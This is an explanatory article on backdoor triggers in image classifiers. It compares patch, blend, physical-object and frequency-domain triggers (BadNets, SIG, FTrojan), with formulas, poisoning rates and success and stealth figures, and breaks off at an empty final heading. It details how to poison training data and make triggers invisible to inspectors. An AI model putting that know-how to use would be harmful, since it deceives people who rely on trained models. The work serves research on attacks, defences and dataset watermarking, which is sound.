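# Visible and invisible triggers in image backdoors: stealth, signal strength and watermark design

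## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a network. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, the network returns a label that someone picked beforehand. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the idea into deep learning with small visible marks, and researchers have since built triggers that range from a white square in a corner to faint changes in every pixel. Most of this work treats backdoors as attacks, but dataset owners also use triggers as ownership watermarks.

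A network receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour image H pixels high and W pixels wide has H × W × 3 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each value runs from 0 to 255, though many papers rescale this to 0 to 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. A trigger is a rule for altering that list. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines it as a function that takes an image and returns an image. If we call this function T, then T(x) is the triggered version of the image x.

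### How a poisoned training set plants the rule

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering the training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the researchers selected training images from outside class 0 (5, 10 or 20% of the training set, depending on the run), put a 3 × 3 white square in one corner of each, and changed their labels to class 0. They left everything else unchanged and trained the model as normal.

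Training means searching for the weights θ that make a total penalty, the loss, as small as possible. Gu and colleagues write the loss as a single sum over the training set. For a poisoned set it helps to split the sum in two, much as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, do in their survey of the field:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{j\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\,t\big)$$

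Here C is the set of clean images with their true labels y, P is the set of poisoned images, t is the target label, f is the network, and ℓ is the penalty for one image, which is large when the network gives the listed label a low probability. The attack changes the training data but not the training code. Li and colleagues add a third term for how easily a person or a program can detect the poisoned images. Using a simple patch or blend is equivalent to giving that term zero weight.

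The way the penalty is calculated explains much of why a network learns the trigger instead of treating a few odd labels as noise. With the standard penalty, ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the listed label, each image pushes up the score of that label with a force of 1 − p. A network that has begun to recognise trucks might give "bird" a probability of 0.01 for a triggered picture of a truck labelled "bird", so this image pushes with a force of 0.99. An ordinary bird that the network already classifies with probability 0.95 pushes with a force of only 0.05. The poisoned images therefore affect the next update far more than their number suggests. They show trucks, frogs and ships, and the only thing they share is the trigger. The network could memorise them one by one, but linking the trigger to "bird" lowers all their penalties together and barely raises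 the penalties on the clean images, which don't contain it. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the trigger as a strong feature of the target label, which seems right because it works as evidence for "bird" in the way that a beak does.

There is direct evidence that networks rely on this shortcut. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tracked the loss on poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end, so the network had learned little about what those images showed. When they put the trigger on every training image of one class, the trained model misclassified that entire class whenever the trigger was absent.

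### Attack success rate, benign accuracy and poisoning rate

Three numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that receive the chosen label. Turner and colleagues count only images that did not belong to the target class in the first place:

$$\text{ASR}=\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x))=t \;\big|\; y\neq t\big]$$

Popovic and colleagues include target-class images when they calculate the ASR, and remark that this choice matters little when the ASR is close to 100%. It matters more when the ASR is low. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate model that ignores the trigger still scores about 10% if target-class images are counted and close to 0% if they are excluded. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a lowest ASR of 9.8% in experiments on handwritten digits, which is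 best read as no backdoor.

Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary images. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, and it can be very small. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks under one protocol. In that comparison, a visible patch on 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images (150 out of 50,000) gave an ASR of 100%, while benign accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for a model without a backdoor. Testing a model on clean images therefore does not expose a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger that activates it.

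Poisoning rates are not always directly comparable, because papers divide by different totals. Turner and colleagues report theirs as a share of the target class, so their 6% is 0.6% of the whole training set.

### Changed labels, clean labels and control over training

The truck labeled "bird" is an example of a changed-label attack. The weakness of this attack is that the label looks wrong to anyone who checks, however faint the trigger. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

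A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is true. The network can then classify a bird from the picture alone, so the trigger adds little useful information. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the poisoned images slightly, so that the contents were harder to recognise but a person would still agree with the label. With that change, 75 images were enough to pass 50% on half of the classes. Clean-label attacks remain the weaker kind, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that they generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower ASR. The size of the target class also limits the poisoning rate, since one class makes up only 1% of a dataset with a hundred equal classes.

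Attackers also differ in what they control. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) sorts them into two main groups, those who only supply data and those who run the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a supplier who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 gave an ASR above 90%. Gu and colleagues studied the second group, using the case of a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The company can change anything about the training as long as the network it returns has the agreed structure and passes the customer's accuracy check. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks that edit the weights of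 a finished model, which requires no poisoned data.

The difference in access complicates almost every comparison between triggers. Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested, five need only data, four need control of the training, and one modifies a trained model. Two of the least visible, WaNet (which warps the image slightly) and BppAttack (which coarsens its colours), need control of the training. A dataset owner who wants a watermark can usually only supply data, and so cannot assume that results from these attacks carry over.

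### Patches and perturbations

Most triggers take one of two general forms. A patch trigger replaces the pixels of a small area:

$$T(x)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p$$

The mask m is 1 inside the area and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplication value by value. Outside the mask the image does not change at all. A perturbation trigger adds a small change δ to most pixels:

$$T(x)=x+\delta$$

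Pixel values that would fall outside the permitted range are set to the nearest limit. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) uses both forms of trigger: a 3 × 3 black-and-white patch in a corner, and a slowly varying pattern added to the whole picture, with values of at most 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Blending, which Chen and colleagues introduced, is a perturbation rather than a third form of trigger. It mixes the image x with a second picture k, giving (1 − α)x + αk. The change is therefore δ = α(k − x), so with α = 0.2 no value can move by more than a fifth of the range. A warp such as WaNet's moves pixels around instead of adding anything. The difference between the original and warped images can still be called δ, but it varies from picture to picture, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* points out that its size is not always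 bounded.

A patch is also a change added to an image (δ = m ⊙ (p − x)), but it changes a few pixels a lot, while the other form changes nearly all of them a little. Some triggers fall in between. Turner and colleagues made a fainter corner mark by raising or lowering the existing pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 out of 255, so that some of the original picture shows through.

### Scoring the change to an image

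The commonest score for how much a trigger alters a picture is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all n values of the squared difference between the two images:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(T(x)_i-x_i\big)^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 or 1 depending on the scale. A higher PSNR means less change, and an increase of ten decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

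PSNR is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE), which averages squared error over the whole image, so a concentrated change and a diffuse one can have the same PSNR. If a 3 × 3 patch on a 32 × 32 image shifts every value under it by half the range, nine of the 1,024 pixels change, the MSE is 9/1,024 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0022, and the PSNR is 26.6 dB. Shifting every value in the image by about 12 steps out of 255 also gives a PSNR of 26.6 dB.

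Two other scores try to come closer to human sight. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows of the two images, and reaches 1 when they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images through an already trained network and measures how far apart its internal responses are, with 0 for no difference. Tajalli and colleagues report all of these for CIFAR-10:

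| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest change to one value (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 | 0.811 |
| Blend | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 | 0.191 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 | 0.173 |

The patch is a milder change than the blend by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, and its LPIPS score is almost the same as that of a warp designed to be imperceptible. Only the last column sets the patch apart. All of these scores also require the original image, which someone looking through a dataset does not have. They are useful for comparing triggers of the same kind but rather poor for comparing a patch with a perturbation.

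### The discrete cosine transform

Some perturbation triggers are easier to describe as waves than as pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, and each coefficient gives the amplitude of one wave.

A row of four grey pixels shows how DCT coefficients relate to pixels. The DCT has four waves for such a row: a flat one, then half a cycle, a full cycle and one and a half cycles across the row. The uniform row 100, 100, 100, 100 has the coefficients 200, 0, 0, 0 under the usual scaling, because it contains only the flat wave. Raising the third coefficient from 0 to 10 and converting back gives 105, 95, 95, 105, so changing one coefficient changes every pixel a little. Adding 10 to the first pixel alone changes all four coefficients, by about 5, 6.5, 5 and 2.7. In a full image the waves run both across and down, but a change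 to a few coefficients still spreads over the image, and a change to a small patch of pixels still spreads over the coefficients. The sum of the squared changes is the same whether it is calculated from pixels or coefficients (100 in both examples), so the choice between them does not affect PSNR.

### Intensity, strength and two kinds of stealth

Trigger intensity is how much the trigger changes the image. Lin and colleagues define it by the setting that controls each trigger, such as the size or opacity of a patch, the amplitude of an added wave, or the degree of a warp. Trigger strength is how reliably a model learns the trigger and responds to it, usually measured by attack success rate (ASR). Intensity depends only on the image, while strength also depends on the poisoning rate, the network and chance.

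With WaNet, triggers of the same intensity can produce very different attack success rates (ASR). Tajalli and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 five times with the same warp and 5% poisoning rate, changing only the random seed, and the ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, it was 22%. Intensity does matter when it is low. Using a patch on handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues found that training with the faintest opacity they tried left no working backdoor, even when the patch in the test images was fully opaque. With the next higher opacity in training, the ASR on fully opaque patches was 35.5%, and with the one after that it was about 94%.

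Stealth also needs to be divided into two kinds, visual and statistical. Visual stealth is how hard the trigger is for a person to notice, which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS approximate imperfectly. Statistical stealth is how hard it is for software to detect, in either the images or the model. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the network's internal responses and its weights, then checked whether the measures ranked the attacks alike, on a scale where +1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The image measures agreed fairly well with one another (+0.69 on average), but not with measures of the internal responses (−0.09) or the weights (−0.28). BppAttack left the smallest trace in the images but one of the larger ones in the weights.

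A failed backdoor also leaves little trace. When Tajalli and colleagues cut BppAttack's poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images, one measure of its trace in the internal responses fell from 1.36 to 0.05. The ASR also fell, to 4.7%, so the low trace value was not evidence of stealth.

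## Why a patch is easy to see

Gu and colleagues had little reason to hide the patch trigger from people when they introduced it, because the customer in their scenario never looks through the poisoned training set. Visibility became a problem once attackers and dataset owners began placing triggers in data that other people might inspect.

### The first patch experiments

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels near the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They then ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the chosen label, and the error on clean images rose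 by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to raise every digit's label by one, so that a 3 was classified as a 4, and this failed for 0.56% of triggered images. Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough, which is a lot by later standards.

The second set of experiments used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph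 can't establish a success rate.

### Why a patch is easy for a network to learn

Most image classifiers of that period were convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, multiplying the pixels by the weights at each position and adding up the results. A patch a few pixels wide fits under one filter. For example, a 5 × 5 filter could have a weight of 1 on the nine central pixels and −9/16 on the sixteen around them. It gives 0 on any uniform area, because the two groups cancel, and 9 when centred on a white 3 × 3 square on black. Training can find such a filter quickly, and a single strong response is then enough to detect the trigger. A faint pattern spread over the picture gives only a weak response at each position, and later layers have to add these up.

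In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They found none in the traffic-sign networks, probably because the signs and the stickers on them appear in many sizes and at many angles. Instead, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

Patches also work outside convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut a picture into a grid of squares and process each square as a unit. *PASTA* (2026) describes triggers that fill one square as highly effective but visible. *BackWeak* (2025) found that even a plain 5 × 5 white square could plant a backdoor that passed from one network to smaller ones trained to imitate it.

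A patch is also practical because a sticker does to a real object roughly what the formula does to an image file. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera or the software, but how well the sticker works depends on the training images. For *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) printed images with a BadNets patch and photographed the prints. The ASR fell from 99.6% to 0% on pictures of dogs and to 6.7% on pictures of food. They attribute the drop to the trigger being uniform, since a network trained on one exact patch learns to respond only to that patch. Gu and colleagues had scaled their stickers with the signs, which may be why the Post-it worked. When Wang and colleagues attached a printed chessboard pattern to people's faces, the ASR was 69%. In that test, software aligned every face before classification,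 so the patch kept a fairly constant size and position.

### A large change in a few pixels

A patch puts all of its change in one place. A 4 × 4 patch on a 32 × 32 image covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, or 1.56%. If each value under it changes by half the brightness range, then on the 0-to-1 scale

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{16}{1024}\times 0.5^2\approx 0.0039,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.0039}\approx 24\text{ dB}$$

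Spreading the same squared error evenly over the image changes each value by √0.0039 = 0.0625, or about 16 levels out of 255. The patch changed its pixels by about 128 levels, so spreading the error over 64 times the area makes the change only eight times smaller. In general, if a patch covers a share p of the image and changes each pixel it covers by c, the evenly spread version changes every pixel by c√p, because squared error grows with the square of the change.

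How visible a 16-level change is depends on how it is arranged across the pixels. If every value goes up by 16, the picture is slightly brighter, and few people would notice without the original beside it. If some pixels go up and their neighbours go down, the result is grain, which shows in a clear sky or on smooth skin. If the changes form a recognisable shape, that shape is faintly visible. Spreading a trigger across the image therefore does not by itself make it invisible. Reducing the change to 2 levels per pixel cuts the squared error to 1/64, for a PSNR of about 42 dB.

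LPIPS also doesn't capture how concentrated a patch's changes are. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* cites a rule of thumb that people generally perceive a change when the LPIPS distance exceeds 0.5. The BadNets patches in its tests scored below 0.11, so by that rule a plain patch would count as imperceptible.

### Sharp edges and the spectrum of a square

The brightness of a patch jumps at its border, usually within one pixel. The effect is easiest to calculate for a single row of the image. Suppose the patch raises w neighbouring pixels by h and leaves the rest alone. The Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, gives the amount of each wave in this change. Its magnitudes have the convenience of not depending on where in the row the patch sits. For a wave of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, the magnitude is a geometric series with w terms:

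$$|D(f)|=h\left|\sum_{n=0}^{w-1}e^{-2\pi i f n}\right|=h\left|\frac{\sin(\pi w f)}{\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

For a slow wave, all w pixels lie on nearly the same part of the cycle, so their contributions add up to almost wh. As the frequency rises, they first cancel completely at f = 1/w, where exactly one cycle fits inside the patch. For a patch four pixels wide, that is one cycle every four pixels, or half the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. A narrower patch has a broader spectrum, and a single pixel contains every frequency equally. For a square patch, the two-dimensional spectrum is the product of the horizontal and vertical factors, divided by h because both factors include the height.

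In natural images, by contrast, power (the squared magnitude) falls roughly as 1/f². *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found this slope in 12,000 samples of 128 × 128 pixels from a standard set of photographs, and *NFIG* (2025), a paper on image generation, relies on the same rule. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, give the intuitive reason that colours mostly change gradually across a picture, with few sudden jumps. The table compares power along one direction of a 32-pixel-wide image, with each column scaled to 100% at one cycle across the image.

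| Cycles across the image | Single pixel | 4-pixel patch | Natural image (1/f² rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 6% |
| 12 | 100% | 8% | 0.7% |

The 4-pixel patch has no power at exactly 8 and 16 cycles, because a whole number of waves fits inside it, but it has power between them. At 12 cycles, its relative power is about eleven times that of a natural image.

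A small patch stands out because its opposite edges are so close together that little of its energy goes into slow waves. Only 1.56% of the squared change from a uniform 4 × 4 patch goes into the average brightness of the image, the same as the share of the area it covers. Sharp edges alone don't explain all of this, because photographs are full of edges too, and the spectrum of a wide square also falls off roughly as 1/f² along each axis, apart from ripples.

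A viewer sees the patch as an abrupt change in a smooth part of the picture, not as a change in the image's spectrum. The 1/f² rule is an average over whole images, and regions vary in how much fine detail they have to hide an edge. Clear sky has almost none, while gravel and leaves have plenty, so the same patch can be glaring in one picture and fairly discreet in another.

### Unrelated content in a fixed place

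A patch, such as a black-and-white grid in the corner of a photograph of a dog, is easy to see because it has nothing to do with the rest of the image. Nguyen and Tran (2021) argue in *WaNet* that people are excellent at spotting a part of an image that doesn't belong, but poor at noticing slight changes of shape. They asked 40 people to pick out the altered images among pictures of traffic signs. The participants mistook 8.7% of the patched images for clean ones, compared with 38.6% of the images altered by WaNet's warp.

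A patch's position can also make it look out of place. A corner patch is placed without regard to the picture's composition, and in a face photograph it may lie outside the face. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) highlighted the image regions behind a network's prediction. For the BadNets attack, the highlighted area was mostly in the lower right corner, away from the face.

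The fixed position matters most when someone looks at many images. One odd square might be a damaged file or a logo, but the same square in the same corner of fifty pictures is hard to dismiss. Averaging the images makes the repetition plain, because the individual scenes blur into grey while the patch remains visible. Suppose 500 poisoned images join 5,000 genuine bird images under the label "bird", and the patch raises its pixels by 128 levels. In the average of all 5,500 images, the patch area is about 12 levels too bright. If a typical pixel varies by 60 levels from picture to picture, chance would typically shift that average by only about 0.8 levels.

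### Blends and fainter patches

Chen and colleagues' blended trigger was an early attempt to make the change less visible. They mixed photographs of faces with either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a pattern of random coloured pixels. When the opacity was 20%, they could clearly see the cartoon, like a watermark over the face, but found the random pattern hard to notice. They judged this themselves from example images and did not test it on other people.

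Opacity cannot explain the difference, because it was the same. On a mid-grey picture, a random pattern at 20% opacity produces a root-mean-square change of about 15 levels per value, close to the 16 levels of the spread-out patch. The random pattern resembles the grain of a poor camera. The cartoon has outlines and large areas of one colour, which the eye can follow across the picture even when each pixel changes only a little. A network can learn the cartoon from very faint copies. With 115 poisoned images and the cartoon at only 2% opacity in training, the ASR was 83% at 20% opacity in testing.

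A blended trigger covers the whole image and has no hard border, but it is still an unrelated picture placed in the same position each time. In Nguyen and Tran's test, participants mistook only 1.4% of blended images for clean ones, so the blends were easier to spot than the patches. Zeng and colleagues found excess high frequencies in both blended and patched images. They attribute those in blended images to the greater variation between neighbouring pixels when two unrelated pictures are mixed.

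Another approach is to make the patch fainter. At an opacity of 20%, the 4 × 4 patch from the calculation above changes its pixels by about 25 levels instead of 128, and the PSNR rises from 24 to 38 dB. Despite the higher PSNR, a square 25 levels brighter than its surroundings still shows on a plain background. Fading multiplies every wave in the patch by the same factor, so its spectrum keeps its shape and its edges stay just as abrupt.

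More recent designs try to match the patch to the picture. *PASTA* adds a pattern to the existing pixels instead of replacing them, so some of the original detail survives. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) shifts the patch towards the average colour of the area it covers and gives it a faint texture, weaker in plain images than in busy ones. This removes much of the contrast in brightness and colour. The texture's pattern is still the same in every image, since the network needs something constant to learn.

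### Visible objects that nobody suspects

A trigger can arguably be visually stealthy even when it is easy to notice. People notice sunglasses on a face, for example, but hardly anyone would think of them as a trigger.

Glasses can be a very effective trigger. Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition needed only about 50 poisoned images when the trigger was a pair of glasses pasted onto the photographs. They also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles. With real sunglasses as the trigger, 40 poisoned images, including 20 real photographs of the four friends not being tested, were enough for every test photograph of two of the friends to receive the chosen label. For the other three, the attack success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses, perhaps because thin frames cover less of the face.

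Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven everyday triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and trained three kinds of face-recognition network. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, six of the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 98% on one of the networks, but the earrings had only 69%. Face-recognition networks rely mainly on the middle of the face, so a trigger at the edge has less influence. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the ASR rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the ASR fell from 99% to 81%. Size doesn't explain the earrings' lower ASR, since the tattoos were about as small.

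These objects score worse than a patch on the usual measures. If sunglasses cover a tenth of a photograph and change those pixels by half the range, the PSNR is 16 dB, compared with 24 dB for the 4 × 4 square. If the person was wearing the sunglasses when the photograph was taken, there is no original image to compare it with, so PSNR cannot be calculated.

Wang and colleagues tested how natural an added object can look by using a generative model to add harnesses to pictures of dogs. Forty people saw ten of these pictures mixed with ten genuine photographs of dogs in harnesses, and had to say which were altered. They were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. For blended images mixed with ordinary ones, they were wrong 1.9% of the time. The tasks differed because every dog in the first test wore a harness, and participants had to judge whether it was real. The first test shows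 that an added object can pass as genuine, but it did not measure whether people overlook the object.

To catch a trigger, an inspector has to notice that it is out of place. Sunglasses are as concentrated and sharp-edged as many patches, but they belong on a face and move with it. This suggests that unrelated content and a fixed position arouse more suspicion than the size of the change does. A trigger can also be an object already in the image. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans, and turned them into triggers by changing only the labels.

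This kind of stealth depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that a red flower looked natural beside a dog but could look unrealistic on a vehicle, so a varied dataset may have no object that suits every class. Changed labels can also reveal the attack, because ten different people labelled with one name look wrong even if their sunglasses look ordinary. Examining the model can reveal a natural-looking trigger too. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) examined a backdoored face-recognition network, and their top five candidates for the trigger included the right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time.

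## Triggers placed in an image's frequencies

A frequency-domain trigger is meant to go unseen, unlike an everyday object used as a trigger, such as sunglasses. It changes a few of the image's DCT coefficients, which alters almost every pixel slightly. The changes are in components of the image that people see poorly.

### What human vision misses

Vision researchers measure contrast sensitivity by showing people striped patterns and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. They measure the stripes' fineness in cycles per degree of visual angle. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. When the stripes differ in brightness, people are best at seeing those of intermediate width. *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* reports a peak at 2 cycles per degree in five observers. In *castleCSF*, a mathematical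 model of contrast sensitivity, sensitivity to static patterns also peaks at an intermediate width.

Stripes that differ only in colour give a different sensitivity curve, which is highest for the coarsest stripes and falls as they get finer. This pattern also appears in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*. Image compression has long relied on this weakness in human vision. For example, JPEG files often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, and viewers see almost no difference.

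How fine a pattern looks depends on how large the picture appears. On a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 cm, about 42 pixels fit into one degree. The finest stripes a pixel grid can show (one cycle every two pixels) then have 21 cycles per degree, far above the frequency at which people see brightness patterns best. But a 32 × 32 image is less than a centimetre wide on that screen, so anyone inspecting it will enlarge it. At ten times the size, the same stripes have 2.1 cycles per degree, which is close to that peak. High frequencies therefore hide a trigger less well in small training images, and a trigger there also has to be faint or confined to colour.

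Texture provides a third kind of cover, called masking. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* estimates the smallest visible change at each point of a picture, partly from how much the surrounding pixels vary. For a local contrast c, the masking part of the threshold is

$$0.115\times\frac{16\,c^{2.4}}{c^{2}+26^{2}}$$

When c rises from 10 to 50, this part of the threshold rises almost twelvefold. From 50 to 250, it rises only about 2.4 times, so making the texture busier has less effect as c grows. The kind of texture also matters. In *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023) cite their earlier finding that the detection threshold is proportional to the product of the background's brightness, contrast and similarity to the target. A fine-grained trigger should therefore be hardest to see in texture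 with a similar grain.

### SIG, a single visible wave

A trigger can be a wave and still be visible. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a single sine wave to photographs of traffic signs. Other researchers call this trigger SIG. For a picture m pixels wide, the change at row i and column j is

$$v(i,j)=\Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

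with an amplitude Δ of 20 grey levels and f = 6 cycles across the picture. Every row receives the same wave, so the picture acquires six pairs of light and dark vertical bands. Barni and colleagues describe the result as almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

The mean square of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so SIG's trigger has an MSE of 200 and a PSNR of 25.1 dB. Later papers report between 25.1 and 25.3 dB. This PSNR is hardly higher than that of a small white patch, and the bands form a regular pattern that the eye can follow across the image.

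SIG is a clean-label trigger, and Barni and colleagues had to put it on 20% of the target class. Because a faint trigger is weak, they made it stronger at test time, when nobody is inspecting a training set. Their fullest demonstration used handwritten digits and a ramp that brightens the picture gradually from left to right. With a ramp of 30 levels on 30% of the 4s, the ASR was 67% when test images carried the same ramp and 90% when they carried one of 80 levels. The ramp did not suit traffic signs, because the network had trouble detecting it in textured photographs.

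### FTrojan, two small coefficients

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, designed a much fainter trigger, FTrojan, around the weaknesses of human vision. Their method converts the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and leaves the brightness channel unchanged. In the colour channels, it takes the DCT of each 32 × 32 block, adds a fixed amount to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, and then reverses both conversions. A CIFAR-10 image is a single block, and every block in a larger image receives the same change.

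Adding a fixed amount to a frequency coefficient is equivalent to adding a fixed pattern of pixels, so FTrojan has the form T(x) = x + δ with the same δ for every image. Only the way of choosing δ is new. The attacker needs access only to some of the training data.

The size of the change follows from the rule that the sum of squared changes is the same in coefficients and in pixels. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues changed each of the two coefficients by 30. In each colour channel this gives

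$$\text{MSE}=\frac{30^2+30^2}{32\times 32}\approx 1.76,\qquad \sqrt{1.76}\approx 1.3\text{ levels}$$

Converting back to red, green and blue roughly doubles the squared change, because the standard conversion multiplies the colour channels by factors of up to about 2. A typical pixel value therefore moves by about 1.9 levels out of 255, which gives a PSNR of about 42 dB. The reported PSNR is 40.9 dB, or 2.3 levels, and rounding to whole numbers during the colour conversions probably explains much of the difference. For comparison, SIG moves a typical value by 14 levels.

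Wang and colleagues compared FTrojan with other triggers on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and a poisoning rate of 5%. The network's accuracy was 87.12% without a backdoor.

| Trigger | ASR | Benign accuracy | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 white patch | 94.80% | 86.01% | 23.8 | 0.941 |
| SIG (one sine wave) | 95.76% | 85.70% | 25.2 | 0.871 |
| Refool (imitates a reflection in glass) | 73.20% | 85.87% | 17.3 | 0.769 |
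| FTrojan | 99.97% | 86.05% | 40.9 | 0.995 |

The 17.1 dB difference between FTrojan and the patch means that FTrojan's squared error is about one fiftieth of the patch's. FTrojan's higher ASR is less informative, because the patch's 94.80% is low for a patch. The patch that Tajalli and colleagues tested did better with far fewer poisoned images. The comparison is good evidence that a very faint trigger can work, but only weak evidence that it works better than a patch.

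Hammoud and Ghanem (2022) confirmed the main result in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*. They tested FTrojan on a different network and obtained an ASR of 99.1% to 100% at poisoning rates of 3% to 10%, with a PSNR of 41.0 dB. The evidence on visibility is weaker, because Wang and colleagues relied on example images and scores such as PSNR. They did not ask viewers to find the altered images, a test that Nguyen and Tran had run for WaNet.

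Those scores can't show whether hiding a trigger in colour helps. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021), the longer first version of the paper, also tests adding the wave directly to the red, green and blue values. Changing all three equally alters brightness, to which the eye is more sensitive than to colour. Yet on CIFAR-10 this RGB trigger had a PSNR of 45.7 dB, against 40.9 dB for the colour trigger, and a slightly higher SSIM. PSNR weights every channel equally, so it favours the smaller change even if people would notice that change more easily. The case for using colour therefore rests on vision research rather than the paper's own measurements.

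The direct version also had a lower ASR, at 96.0% against 99.97%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the frequencies are messier in red, green and blue. A simpler reason may be that the squared change to the values the network receives is about three times as large in the colour version.

FTrojan can also work with true labels, but only with a larger change. In a clean-label test, Wang and colleagues made the contents of the poisoned images harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues had done, and then changed each coefficient by 50 instead of 30. The ASR was 97.7% at a PSNR of 36.0 dB. Using only the high-frequency coefficient lowered the ASR to 94.9%, and using only the middle-frequency one lowered it to 53.3%.

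### Why networks learn such faint signals

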